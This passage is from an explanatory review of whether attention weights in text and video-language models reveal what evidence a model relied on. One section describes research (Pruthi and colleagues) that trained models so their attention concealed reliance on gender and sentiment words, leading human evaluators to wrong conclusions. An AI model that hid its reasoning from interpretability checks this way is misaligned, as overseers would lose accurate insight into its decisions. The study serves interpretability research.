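Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the networks needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall. On two news datasets, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets, because changing the weights can't show much about a network that works almost as well with uniform ones. NExT-GQA as a whole has a similar weakness, because the models seldom needed the labelled frames.

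### Training a model to attend elsewhere

To make the adversarial test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new network to give the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This is harder than finding new weights for one text at a time, because a single set of parameters has to work for every text, but it was still possible. On long film reviews, one such network scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, even though its attention weights differed from the original's by close to the maximum possible amount. The weights were usually less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, but the experiment confirmed that networks with very different attention can behave almost identically.

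To test whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set to a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. The table shows that network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews, single sentences | Film reviews, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
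| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the original weights beat those that the simpler network learned for itself. The adversarial weights did much worse, except on the anaemia data. So ordinary training produces weights that pick out informative words, and replacement weights that leave the predictions unchanged usually don't. This is good evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about what the recurrent network relied on, because a word can be useful to the simpler network without having been decisive in the recurrent one.

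Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide their reliance on particular words. They chose tasks in which certain words were known to matter, such as "he" and "she" in biographies when the task is to identify a person's gender. During training, they added a penalty

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - a)$$

where $a$ is the total attention weight on those words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With no weight on the words, the penalty is zero. At half the total weight it is $0.69\lambda$, and it grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1.

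The results below are for BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1. The weights are averages over heads, and all figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy without the key words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Weight on the key words | Accuracy with the penalty | Weight on the key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
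| Gender of the person | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| Positive or negative review | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 |
| Admission from a reference letter | 68.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 | 76.2 | under 0.1 |

The review task is the closest to the video case. Each text was a sentence from a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review sentence counted as a key word. The penalised model gave the review almost none of its measured attention, yet it was right 90.9 per cent of the time. It must have used the review, because the Wikipedia sentence contains no information about whether the reviewer liked the film. However, two smaller kinds of model lost accuracy on this task when Pruthi and colleagues penalised their attention in the same way.

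Three graduate students drew the wrong conclusion from attention weights when they examined a recurrent model's occupation predictions with the highly weighted words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although both models used gender.

The experiment shows that a model can rely strongly on an input that has a low attention weight. It doesn't show that the weights of ordinary video models mislead, because no ordinary video model has had this kind of training. Pruthi and colleagues found two ways this happened. In recurrent models, information about the key words had already moved into neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on gendered pronouns to zero after training, a recurrent model still identified more than 99 per cent of genders correctly. In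 their simplest model, which couldn't move information between words before the attention layer, the vectors of the key words grew longer to make up for their low weights.

### Weight times vector

Vector length matters because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector before passing anything on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

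$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $f$ turns it into the value vector and then into the form the head adds to the rest of the network. They measure the contribution of position $j$ by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of by $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

In the kitchen clip, treat each frame as a single token. Suppose a head gives the frame at second 5 a weight of 0.60 and the frame at second 25 a weight of 0.15. If the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2.0, the contributions are

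$$0.60 \times 0.1 = 0.06, \qquad 0.15 \times 2.0 = 0.30$$

The frame at second 25 has a quarter of the weight but contributes five times as much. Plotted over time, the weights would peak outside the labelled segment and the contributions inside it.

The example, in which one vector is 20 times as long as the other, is more extreme than most real cases. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in the BERT head with the most variable lengths, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. In a typical head, most lengths were within about a fifth of the average, so for ordinary words the ranking by contribution will often resemble the ranking by weight. The big differences came from a few special tokens. BERT gives high weights to a marker that separates passages, but the marker's vectors are short where its weights are high, so it contributes little. Attention sinks in video models,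 which receive high weights whatever the question, raise the same problem.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether contributions match words to their translations better than weights do. In a German-to-English translation model, they compared each method's word pairs with pairs that people had marked. When they matched source words to the word the model was reading, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with contributions. When they matched source words to the word the model was about to write, the rates were 47.7 and 41.4 per cent, so the choice of word made a larger difference than the choice of method.

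Even a long vector need not affect the answer. It has a direction as well as a length, and it may point in a direction that makes "a cup" neither more nor less likely. Other parts of the network can also cancel it or make it unnecessary. Leaving out some scaling steps, an attention block updates the vector at position $i$ like this:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_j)$$

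The sum over $h$ runs over the heads, so if one head adds a vector that favours "a cup" and another adds its opposite, the two cancel, although both heads may put a high weight on the same frame. Kobayashi and colleagues account for this by summing a token's contributions across all the heads in a layer before measuring the length of the sum. Their method does not follow that sum into later layers, which can amplify it, leave it unused or reverse it.

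The first term, $x_i$, is the residual connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. Suppose the word "picks" in the question gathers information about the cup from second 25 in layer 10, and the last token of the prompt collects it from "picks" in layer 20. The answer then relies on the frame at second 25, but the last token's weights on that frame could be close to zero in every layer, so a curve of the last token's attention would miss it.

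### Faithful and plausible explanations

An attention map can look convincing and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Explanations often have one property without the other. A map that highlights the woman's hand on the cup is a plausible explanation for the answer "a cup", but it is unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer to any question about a kitchen. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) warns of the same problem in text models, where attention maps often show sensible linguistic patterns even though the computation works differently.

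Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human labels to judge whether an explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation has to show what the model used, even when the model was wrong. Human labels, such as the segments marked in NExT-GQA, show what it should have used. If a model finds the cup at second 5, outside the labelled segment, and its attention peaks there, the attention map is faithful, but the answer fails the grounded-answer test.

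The labelled segments are still useful once there is independent evidence that a map reflects what the model relied on. Comparing the map with the labelled segment can then show whether the model relied on the evidence people would use. Xiao and colleagues made that comparison without first establishing that averaged attention weights are faithful.

A correlation between well-placed attention and correct answers does not show that the model used the frames it attended to. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users could learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones from the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Well-placed attention is more common among correct answers to the hardest NExT-GQA questions, which suggests that the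 model used those frames, but this can't replace a test of what it used.

They also question heat maps in general, because giving each part of the input its own score assumes that the parts contribute independently. To answer the kitchen question, a model may need one frame that shows the fridge closing and another that shows the cup, and neither frame helps much alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model, task or kind of input. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail on some inputs, and a single counterexample shows little. By that standard, the 2019 studies show that attention weights are unreliable in some recurrent text classifiers and fairly informative in others, but they do not establish how faithful the weights are in every model.

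### Newer language models

The networks in these studies are small and old, whereas most current video-language models are built on decoder-only language models, which produce text one token at a time. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, described earlier attempts to settle the debate as inconclusive. Several 2025 and 2026 studies of decoder-only models have since supported the doubts about averaged weights.

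*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word, and found that attention was nearly the same whether or not the model obeyed. When the model was most inclined to use the word, the average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The kind that drew the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and only one of the others did. That comparison used 36 cases and averaged attention over the heads in a single layer.

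These two studies measured attention without changing it. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the weights on punctuation and on words such as "of" and "the" in four language models. They added a constant to those tokens' scores before the softmax step, in every head and layer. Average attention to the tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent in the models they checked. Two models showed no significant improvement, one seemed to get worse, and the fourth improved at short distances but worsened by roughly as much at long ones. The models have at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the weights may have changed less at longer distances.

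Dangal and Shakya also argue from a comparison of two models of similar size, but the comparison does not support their view. Average attention falls faster with distance in a Llama model than in OPT, and the Llama model was worse at retrieving facts from further back (58.5 against 84.0 per cent at 80 tokens). They present this as the opposite of what one would predict from the attention weights, but it is what one would expect if attention mattered. Their table contains better evidence for their view. Between 10 and 80 tokens, OPT's average attention fell by about 70 per cent while its retrieval success rose from 36 to 84 per cent. Even this is hard to interpret, because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

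All three studies averaged over heads. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) found that this average is often a poor guide, but that the individual weights contain useful information. In one example, where a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head gave high weights to the lengths of the three field goals in the text, while two others gave high weights to words that seem unrelated to the question.

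Their method gives each head its own coefficient. The score of a passage $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients, they remove random parts of the text, measure how the probability of the original response changes, and choose the values of $\theta_{\ell h}$ that best predict those changes. After that, the method can score passages in new texts without removing anything. A plain average is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

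Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the learned scores are about as reliable as methods that remove parts of the text separately for each example. This result revises the 2019 conclusions but does not overturn them. Attention weights can indicate reliance in a decoder-only model, but the researchers had to measure reliance directly to learn which heads to trust. They also judged the method by the effect of removing text, as Jacovi and Goldberg's rule requires, rather than by what people considered relevant. Their experiments used text, so they do not show whether the approach works for video frames.

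Other methods combine attention with gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes one that does this separately for each token the model generates. Serrano and Smith's results also support combining the two, since multiplying attention weights by gradients often identified decisive items slightly better than gradients alone.

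### Attention inside and outside the labelled segment

The objection applies differently to the models that Xiao and colleagues analysed. The dual models resemble Jain and Wallace's networks, so where attention peaks may make little difference to the answer when neighbouring frames have similar vectors. FrozenBiLM's averaged attention weights leave out vector lengths and any information that reached the answer through other tokens.

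The location of a model's attention does not prove whether the model used the labelled segment, so the published figures do not set an upper or lower limit on how many answers were ungrounded. About 77 per cent of FrozenBiLM's correct answers came with a misplaced attention segment, but some of those answers may have relied on the labelled frames, and some of the other 23 per cent may not have.

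## The case that selected heads show where the evidence is

An analyst could find the few attention heads that matter and examine only those, instead of averaging over all of a model's heads. Du and colleagues tried this on recent video-language models and found five heads in each model whose attention tends to fall on the relevant part of the video, often even when the model answers incorrectly.

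The task was temporal localisation, in which the model receives a description of an event, such as "a man is exercising beside a car", and must predict when the event starts and ends. The labelled interval is therefore the correct answer, whereas in NExT-GQA it marks the evidence for the answer. The score is mean IoU, on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Finding the heads

To measure how much a head matters, Du and colleagues blocked its attention from the words of the description to the video. They set those weights to zero and left every other head alone. The head's importance is the resulting fall in mean IoU:

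$$\text{GCS}_{\ell,h} = \mathcal{M}_{\text{base}} - \mathcal{M}_{\ell,h}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_{\text{base}}$ is the score of the intact model and $\mathcal{M}_{\ell,h}$ is the score with head $h$ in layer $\ell$ blocked. This technique is called attention knockout.

The researchers ran the test on 500 labelled examples from a training collection that doesn't overlap with their test sets. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, so this took 576,000 runs. Blocking a single head usually changed the score very little, and sometimes raised it slightly. Blocking any of a few heads lowered the score much more, and the researchers kept the five that caused the largest drops. In Qwen3-VL-8B, two of these are in layer 15 and the others are in layers 18, 21 and 29. Repeating the selection with 200 examples gave the same five heads. With 50 examples, three of the five stayed the same, and the two replacements came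 from the original top eight.

Studies of still images had already found similar specialized heads. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes a few heads that consistently mark the part of an image a text refers to. *VERA* (2026) identifies heads that retrieve visual evidence from long inputs, which make up less than 1.65 per cent of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Blocking such heads lowered F1 scores by 4.10 per cent on average, while blocking random heads lowered them by 0.45 per cent.

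However, the selection may not carry over to other models or inputs. TimeLens-8B is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with extra training on localisation, yet only one head is in the top five for both models. The selected heads also change with input length. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) compared image-retrieval heads selected on inputs of about 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and only 60 per cent of the heads selected at the longer length were also selected at the shorter one.

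### From five heads to one interval

To favour words with concentrated attention, Du and colleagues weight each word's attention curve by its entropy, which is low when most of the attention falls on a few frames:

$$H_i = -\sum_j p_i(j)\log p_i(j), \qquad w_i = \exp(-H_i/0.5)$$

Here $p_i(j)$ is the share of word $i$'s video attention that goes to frame $j$, and $w_i$ is that word's weight. If a word spreads its attention evenly over $n$ frames, its entropy is $\log n$ and its weight is $1/n^2$. In the kitchen clip, a word like "a" that spreads its attention evenly over all 40 timestamped steps gets a weight of 1/1,600. A word that attends equally to just four steps gets 1/16, a hundred times as much.

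The blank-video correction for the first visual tokens comes next. The researchers run the model again with every pixel set to zero and compare the two curves:

$$s(j) = \max\left(a^{+}(j)\,\log\frac{a^{+}(j)}{a^{-}(j)},\; 0\right)$$

where $a^{+}$ is the curve from the real video and $a^{-}$ is the curve from the blank one. Suppose the first frame has a share of 0.30 in both. Its corrected value is zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If a later frame has a share of 0.10 in the real video and 0.02 in the blank one, its corrected value is 0.10 × log 5, or 0.16. The peak moves from the first frame to the later one, even though the first frame had three times as much attention. The correction relies on the blank video producing the same bias as the real one.

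The researchers averaged the corrected curves of the five heads, kept the frames with at least 20 per cent of the peak value, and turned them into the interval used for cropping. With Qwen3-VL-8B, they cropped the video and asked the model again for about 16 per cent of the examples in QVHighlights-TimeLens, one of their three test sets.

The largest gain was 3.5 points of mean IoU, from 51.8 to 55.3, by MiMo-VL-7B on that test set. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.5 points there and Molmo2-8B gained 2.4. On the other two test sets, the three models gained between 1.3 and 1.9 points. Variants of the procedure, tested below with Qwen3-VL-8B on QVHighlights-TimeLens, show where the gain comes from.

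| Procedure | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Model's first answer, without attention | 59.4 |
| All heads | 57.5 |
| Five random heads | 58.3 |
| Heads ranked 6th to 10th | 60.6 |
| Top five heads, without the blank-video correction | 60.4 |
| Top five heads, without extra detail per frame | 61.4 |
| Top five heads, full procedure | 61.9 |

Whether the method helped or harmed the model depended on which heads were used. Using only the top head also lowered the score below 59.4. Du and colleagues attribute this to a single head covering too few kinds of event. Adding heads after the fifth made the results slightly worse. Without the blank-video correction, the intervals were often too close to the start of the video. Cropping also lets the model process each remaining frame in more detail, but most of the gain remained when the researchers kept the level of detail constant.

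In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B, the share of video attention that fell inside the true interval was higher than a random baseline for all five heads. This is good evidence that the heads help locate events, because the researchers had selected them for their effect on accuracy, without looking at where their attention fell.

However, the concentration of these heads' attention is a poor guide to which model locates events better. On their project page, Du and colleagues report that the original Qwen3-VL had a higher share of attention inside the true interval than TimeLens-8B. Yet TimeLens-8B is more accurate, with a mean IoU of 65.4 against 59.4. They use the difference in attention to explain why their method helps TimeLens-8B less.

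### Attention before and during the answer

Du and colleagues' central claim is that the five heads attend to the event during prefill, while the model processes the video and the description, but their attention drifts to irrelevant frames during decoding. In one example, the description is of a woman organizing wired earphones, which happens from second 35 to second 38. Attention from the description peaks there, but attention from the answer's tokens peaks around seconds 58 to 64, in a similar-looking scene, and the model outputs that later interval. In another example, attention from the answer goes mostly to the start of the video, and the model outputs "0 to 2 seconds" for an event that begins at second 78.

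The researchers suggest that the words of a description match particular frames, while the digits of a time give little indication of what to look for. An analyst who measured attention only from the answer would conclude that the model never found the event.

To test whether the drift causes errors, they left the video and the prompt unchanged and adjusted only the five heads' attention during decoding. They raised the scores of visual tokens inside the interval found during prefill and lowered the scores of the rest. Mean IoU rose from 59.4 to 60.9, 60 per cent of the gain from the full procedure, so where these heads attend during decoding affects the stated times. A further test could steer attention towards a wrong interval and check whether the stated times change to match. *Gaze Heads* (2026) does something similar with still images. It directs selected heads to a chosen region and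 checks whether the model then describes the object there. Steering randomly chosen heads from the same layers worked much less well.

The evidence on how often attention covers an event that the answer misses is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues took all stated intervals with an IoU below 0.3 and checked whether the interval from prefill attention covered more than 95 per cent of the event. It did in 95 to 99 per cent of these failures, depending on the model and test set. But the attention intervals were long, averaging 48 to 74 per cent of the video.

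For Qwen3-VL-8B on QVHighlights-TimeLens, the intervals averaged 57 per cent of the video's length. If events are spread evenly over the videos, a randomly placed interval of that length would contain a given moment 57 per cent of the time. The actual intervals covered nearly the whole event in 98 per cent of the cases where the model failed, which is clearly better than chance unless the intervals in those cases were much longer than average.

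The comparison also applies a stricter standard to the answers than to the attention. In a 40-second clip, a 23-second interval that contains all of a 5-second event has an IoU of 0.22. That interval would count as a success if it came from attention but as a failure if the model had stated it. When the researchers applied the same standard to both, 72.3 per cent of the attention intervals and 74.1 per cent of the stated ones had an IoU of at least 0.3. The attention intervals had a mean IoU of 0.517, compared with 0.594 for the intervals that the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, stated. Du and colleagues made the attention intervals wide on purpose, so that cropping would rarely remove the event, and they present them as a rough guide to be combined with the model's own answer.

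The drift during decoding matters less for multiple-choice questions. When a model states a time, its attention at each new token can influence the next token, but prefill already determines a single-letter answer. The drift therefore cannot explain why a model picks the right letter while its attention during prefill peaks on irrelevant frames.

### From locating events to answering questions

Locating an event is an easier test for attention than answering a question, because the description of an event already contains the words to match with frames. The question "What does she pick up after closing the fridge?" doesn't contain the answer, "cup", so heads that match words to frames might peak when the fridge closes, just before the evidence for the answer. Multiple-choice options would include "cup", but also objects she doesn't pick up, which may appear elsewhere in the clip.

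Two studies suggest that attention to the right part of a video can still be informative in question answering. *When and Where to Look* (2026) found on two video question-answering datasets that attention identifies the relevant part of the video more reliably when it is concentrated on a few frames than when it is spread out. *Improving Temporal Understanding Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models via Attention Enhancement* (2025) reports that models answer more consistently when more attention from certain key heads falls within the correct time range.

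Results are less encouraging for sports videos with labelled keyframes, the frames that matter for each question. Rai and Kovashka (2026), in *Learning Consistent Temporal Grounding between Related Tasks in Sports Coaching*, used AUROC to find the layer of PerceptionLM-8B with the best visual attention. AUROC here is the probability that a random token from a keyframe gets more attention than a random token from another frame. Chance is 0.5, and the best layer reached only 0.62. The highest-scoring head in that layer gave most of its attention to the first few visual tokens, wherever the keyframes were. Heads were scored partly on how concentrated their attention was and how much of it went to the video, and a head that always attends to the start of a video can do well on both.

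They then changed the attention in that head. Accuracy was 65.8 per cent with the original weights, 68.4 with equal weight on all frames and 71.8 with the weight moved to the keyframes. When they instead chose five heads separately for each input, using a method that avoids heads dominated by the first tokens, moving attention to the keyframes gave 73.4. So attention to the right frames can improve answers. But in the single head, equal weighting, which favours no frame, produced 2.6 of the 6.0 points gained by moving attention to the keyframes.

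A head can also matter even if the frames it attends to most do not. Blocking a head removes everything it passes from the video to the text, not just the information from the frame with the highest weight. One of MiMo-VL-7B's five heads is in the first layer, where the model has not yet combined information from the words of the description. Its attention can depend on single words but not on their combined meaning, so it can't pick out the moment when a man is exercising rather than standing beside the car.

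Du and colleagues define the blocked area as every token from the first video token to the last, which in Qwen3-VL would include the written timestamps. If so, blocking a head could lower the score because the head carries information about time, even if it plays no part in recognizing the event. Testing heads one at a time can also miss heads that perform the same function, since either can compensate when the other is blocked.

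Using labels to select heads can also be circular. Du and colleagues needed labelled intervals to measure accuracy, which they used to select the heads. This is reasonable in localisation, because the interval is the correct answer. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* instead scores heads by how much of their attention falls on labelled evidence. If an analyst used heads chosen this way to argue that a model's answers are grounded, the agreement would come partly from the selection. In the kitchen clip, the labelled segment fills a quarter of the video, so about 288 of the 1,152 heads would peak inside it if the peaks were random. Selecting heads over hundreds of clips removes such luck, but it could still favour heads that reliably peak in seconds 20 to 30 when the answer depends on the cup visible at second 5.

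Du and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, an object or action appears more than once, and the attention interval includes the wrong occurrence. For example, a small plastic bowl appears twice in one video. The model's first answer was right, but attention peaked higher at the bowl's earlier appearance, and the second answer moved towards that appearance.

In the other kind of failure, the five heads give almost no attention to the true interval. Their attention peaks on another eye-catching segment, which the model gives as its answer both before and after the correction. The method therefore fails to find the event, but the attention may still accurately reflect what the model relied on, since it matches the wrong answer. Labelled intervals cannot show whether it does, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

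### Attention on the evidence with a wrong answer

Researchers had noticed a gap between attention and answers before Du and colleagues studied it head by head. In *Number it*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen2-VL-7B, which often gave impossible times, such as "from frame 000 to frame 200" for a video with 19 frames. They added up the attention of all the heads in the final layer and took the two most attended frames as the start and end of the event. On the Charades-STA dataset, these intervals had a mean IoU of 19.8, compared with 7.9 for the model's own answers. Only 3.1 per cent of them matched the event closely, with an IoU of at least 0.7, compared with 2.4 per cent of the model's answers.

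The model's difficulty was mostly in expressing time. When Wu and colleagues printed a number on each frame, the same model's mean IoU rose to 38.5, almost twice what the attention method achieved. Newer models have less to gain from this. Qwen3-VL already receives written timestamps, and Du and colleagues found that adding frame numbers raised its score by only 0.2 points.

The attention that Wu and colleagues measured can't have contributed to the answers. They used the final layer's weights between the words of the description and the frames, and no later layer could carry the resulting information from those words to the position that produces the answer. These weights can still show that the model has information about where the event is. Blocking the heads that Du and colleagues selected lowered accuracy, so those heads did contribute to the answers.

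*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention inside and outside regions of still images that people had marked as evidence. In several families of models, the deeper layers gave more attention to the marked regions, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some wrong answers were refusals, in which the model stated that the image didn't contain the evidence. In another case, a model associated the brand name "logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training data.

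Liu and colleagues then used attention to improve the models' answers. They used about 100 labelled examples to choose the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. They then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention from those layers and asked the question again. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

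That largest gain doesn't show that LLaVA-NeXT-7B had found the evidence itself. Extracting attention from the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention for all four. The other four models, which used their own attention, gained 5.5 points on average. Some of this may come from a new instruction in the prompt to use only words from the picture. The questions were mostly about text in images, so that instruction alone could produce more exact matches. A simpler instruction to focus on the relevant evidence made almost no difference, but it didn't restrict the models to words from the picture.

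When a model attends to the evidence but answers wrongly, it may not have used the information from that region, or it may have used it and misinterpreted it. Liu and colleagues favour the view that models underuse visual evidence, partly because their language components are much larger than their visual ones, but they acknowledge that attention may not capture the whole process. In either case, attending to the right place is not enough for a model to use the evidence correctly. Even when the answer is right, a model's best localisation heads could attend to the labelled segment while the answer still comes from a language shortcut.

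## Whether a heavily attended frame affects the answer

A model's attention can peak outside the labelled segment, on a frame that contributes almost nothing to its answer. Researchers have found image patches, and later whole frames, that receive high attention largely regardless of their content or the question. In such cases the peak does not show which evidence the model used. Blocking these patches usually changes little in image models, but the one comparable test on whole video frames is harder to interpret.

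### Attention sinks in still images

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, plotted the attention from single words to the patches of a picture, mainly in the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some of the highlighted patches were relevant to the word, such as those showing a bird when the word was "bird". But a few others had high weights whatever the word was. In one picture, the same irrelevant patches had high weights for both "knife" and "cup".

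Language models have similar tokens, called attention sinks, which are often punctuation marks or the marker at the start of the text. A common explanation, summarized in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), is that a head's attention has to go somewhere even when nothing matches the query well, and that tokens near the start are available to every later position.

Kang and colleagues found that the vectors of the irrelevant patches had extreme values in the same few dimensions as the vector of the start-of-text marker, whereas those of the relevant patches did not. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, and they come from the language model on which it is built. To detect a sink, the researchers calculate

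$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k^2}}$$

where $x$ is the token's vector of $N$ numbers and $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of special dimensions. The denominator is the typical size of a number in the vector. If that is 0.5 and the number in dimension 1415 is 15, then $\phi$ is 30. A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. In a sample of 100 questions, $\phi$ divided the heavily attended patches into two clearly separate groups.

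The formula doesn't include the question, and because the picture comes first in these models, the question cannot influence which patches become sinks.

Kang and colleagues then used attention knockout to block attention from the text to the sink patches on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in a picture. Performance barely changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random patches. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much shorter than those of other patches, so the sinks added little to the text's representation despite their high attention weights.

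The researchers note two weaknesses in the comparison. Forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state it never saw in training, and they chose new random patches at every layer, whereas the sinks persist from layer to layer. The second weakness probably doesn't explain the result, because a patch blocked in one layer can still pass its content to the text in another. The test also covered only the direct route from the sinks to the text, so patches later in the sequence could still take information from the sinks and pass it on.

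Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten newer models, including Qwen3-VL, using questions about small details in large photographs. They found that a patch becomes a sink when its key vector points in the same direction as the key of the text's sink. In four models, they copied that key onto eight random patches in one layer. Those patches then received 91 to 97 per cent of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9 per cent with a random key of the same length.

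Next, they removed the sinks' pull on attention by editing only their keys, which left the value vectors unchanged. The table shows the results, in percentages, for the four models that had strong sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole input.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Peak on the relevant object before | Peak on the relevant object after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 47 |
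| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 41 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71 | 68 | 0 | 72 |
| Pixtral-12B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 16 |

The edit greatly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's attention map but left 99 per cent of its answers the same. An analyst with only the original map would have found the peak on an irrelevant patch every time. The relevant object gained no attention from the edit, but it often became the peak because the sinks no longer outranked it. The attention those sinks had held went back to the text's sink.

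### Position bias over frames

A sink patch doesn't necessarily change which video frame gets the most attention. If the same corner of the picture is a sink in every frame, it adds roughly the same amount to each frame's total, which flattens the attention curve but leaves its peak in place.

Several studies have found this kind of spatial bias. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that in LLaVA-OneVision's vision encoder, a few fixed positions, such as two near the lower left, had high attention in frame after frame. *HIPPO* (2026) reported that in a 72-billion-parameter video model, patches near the top and bottom edges made up about 20 per cent of all patches but 44 to 58 per cent of the most attended ones.

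A preference for certain frames is a bigger problem because it can determine where attention peaks. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTP*, averaged attention over heads in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and found that the first and last few frames received the most attention in almost every layer, whatever the video and question. In layer 1, 86.8 per cent of the most-attended tenth of visual tokens were in the last 4 of 32 frames, which contain only 12.5 per cent of the tokens.

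The bias may come partly from the language model or from training on still images. *LLaVA-MLB* (2025) gave five video frames to models trained on images and found most of the heavily attended tokens in the last frame, the one closest to the question. In one example, the question was about two teams that appeared earlier in the video.

### Replacing the most attended frame with a black one

*Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of the most attended frame, called the anchor frame, explains the attention it receives. For each of two models, Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the anchor frame was at nearly the same position from one video to the next. In one eight-frame example, it was frame 1 for Video-LLaVA and frame 7 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

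They then replaced the anchor frame with a black image before the vision encoder processed it. Both models still gave the most attention to the same position, and sampling 16 frames instead of 8 barely changed the result. A black frame contains no evidence for any answer, so the attention must have depended mostly on the frame's position. Du and colleagues' blank-video test, described earlier, suggests the same about the first visual tokens.

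Content mattered more in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes frames in pairs. As the researchers blacked out more of the video, starting from the beginning, the anchor tended to be either the first visible pair or the last pair. So the model seems to favour the start and end of the visible video rather than one fixed position. InternVL3.5-8B also favoured frames near the two ends, but Liu and colleagues report no black-frame test for it.

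They average the heads' scores before the softmax, which makes positional preferences especially visible. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the weights and rescaling the result. Suppose each frame is a single token and four heads all give frame 1 a weight of 0.15, while frame 5 gets 0.80 from one head and 0.01 from each of the others. The ordinary average is 0.15 for frame 1 and 0.21 for frame 5, so frame 5 is the peak. The geometric means are 0.15 and 0.03, so frame 1 is the peak, and the head that concentrates on frame 5 has almost no influence.

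They also average over layers, which can have a similar effect. *SAGE* (2026) found that the early and final layers of an image model attended to nearly the same regions for different prompts, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt. An average over all layers could peak in the same place whatever the prompt, even if some layers attend to the relevant frames.

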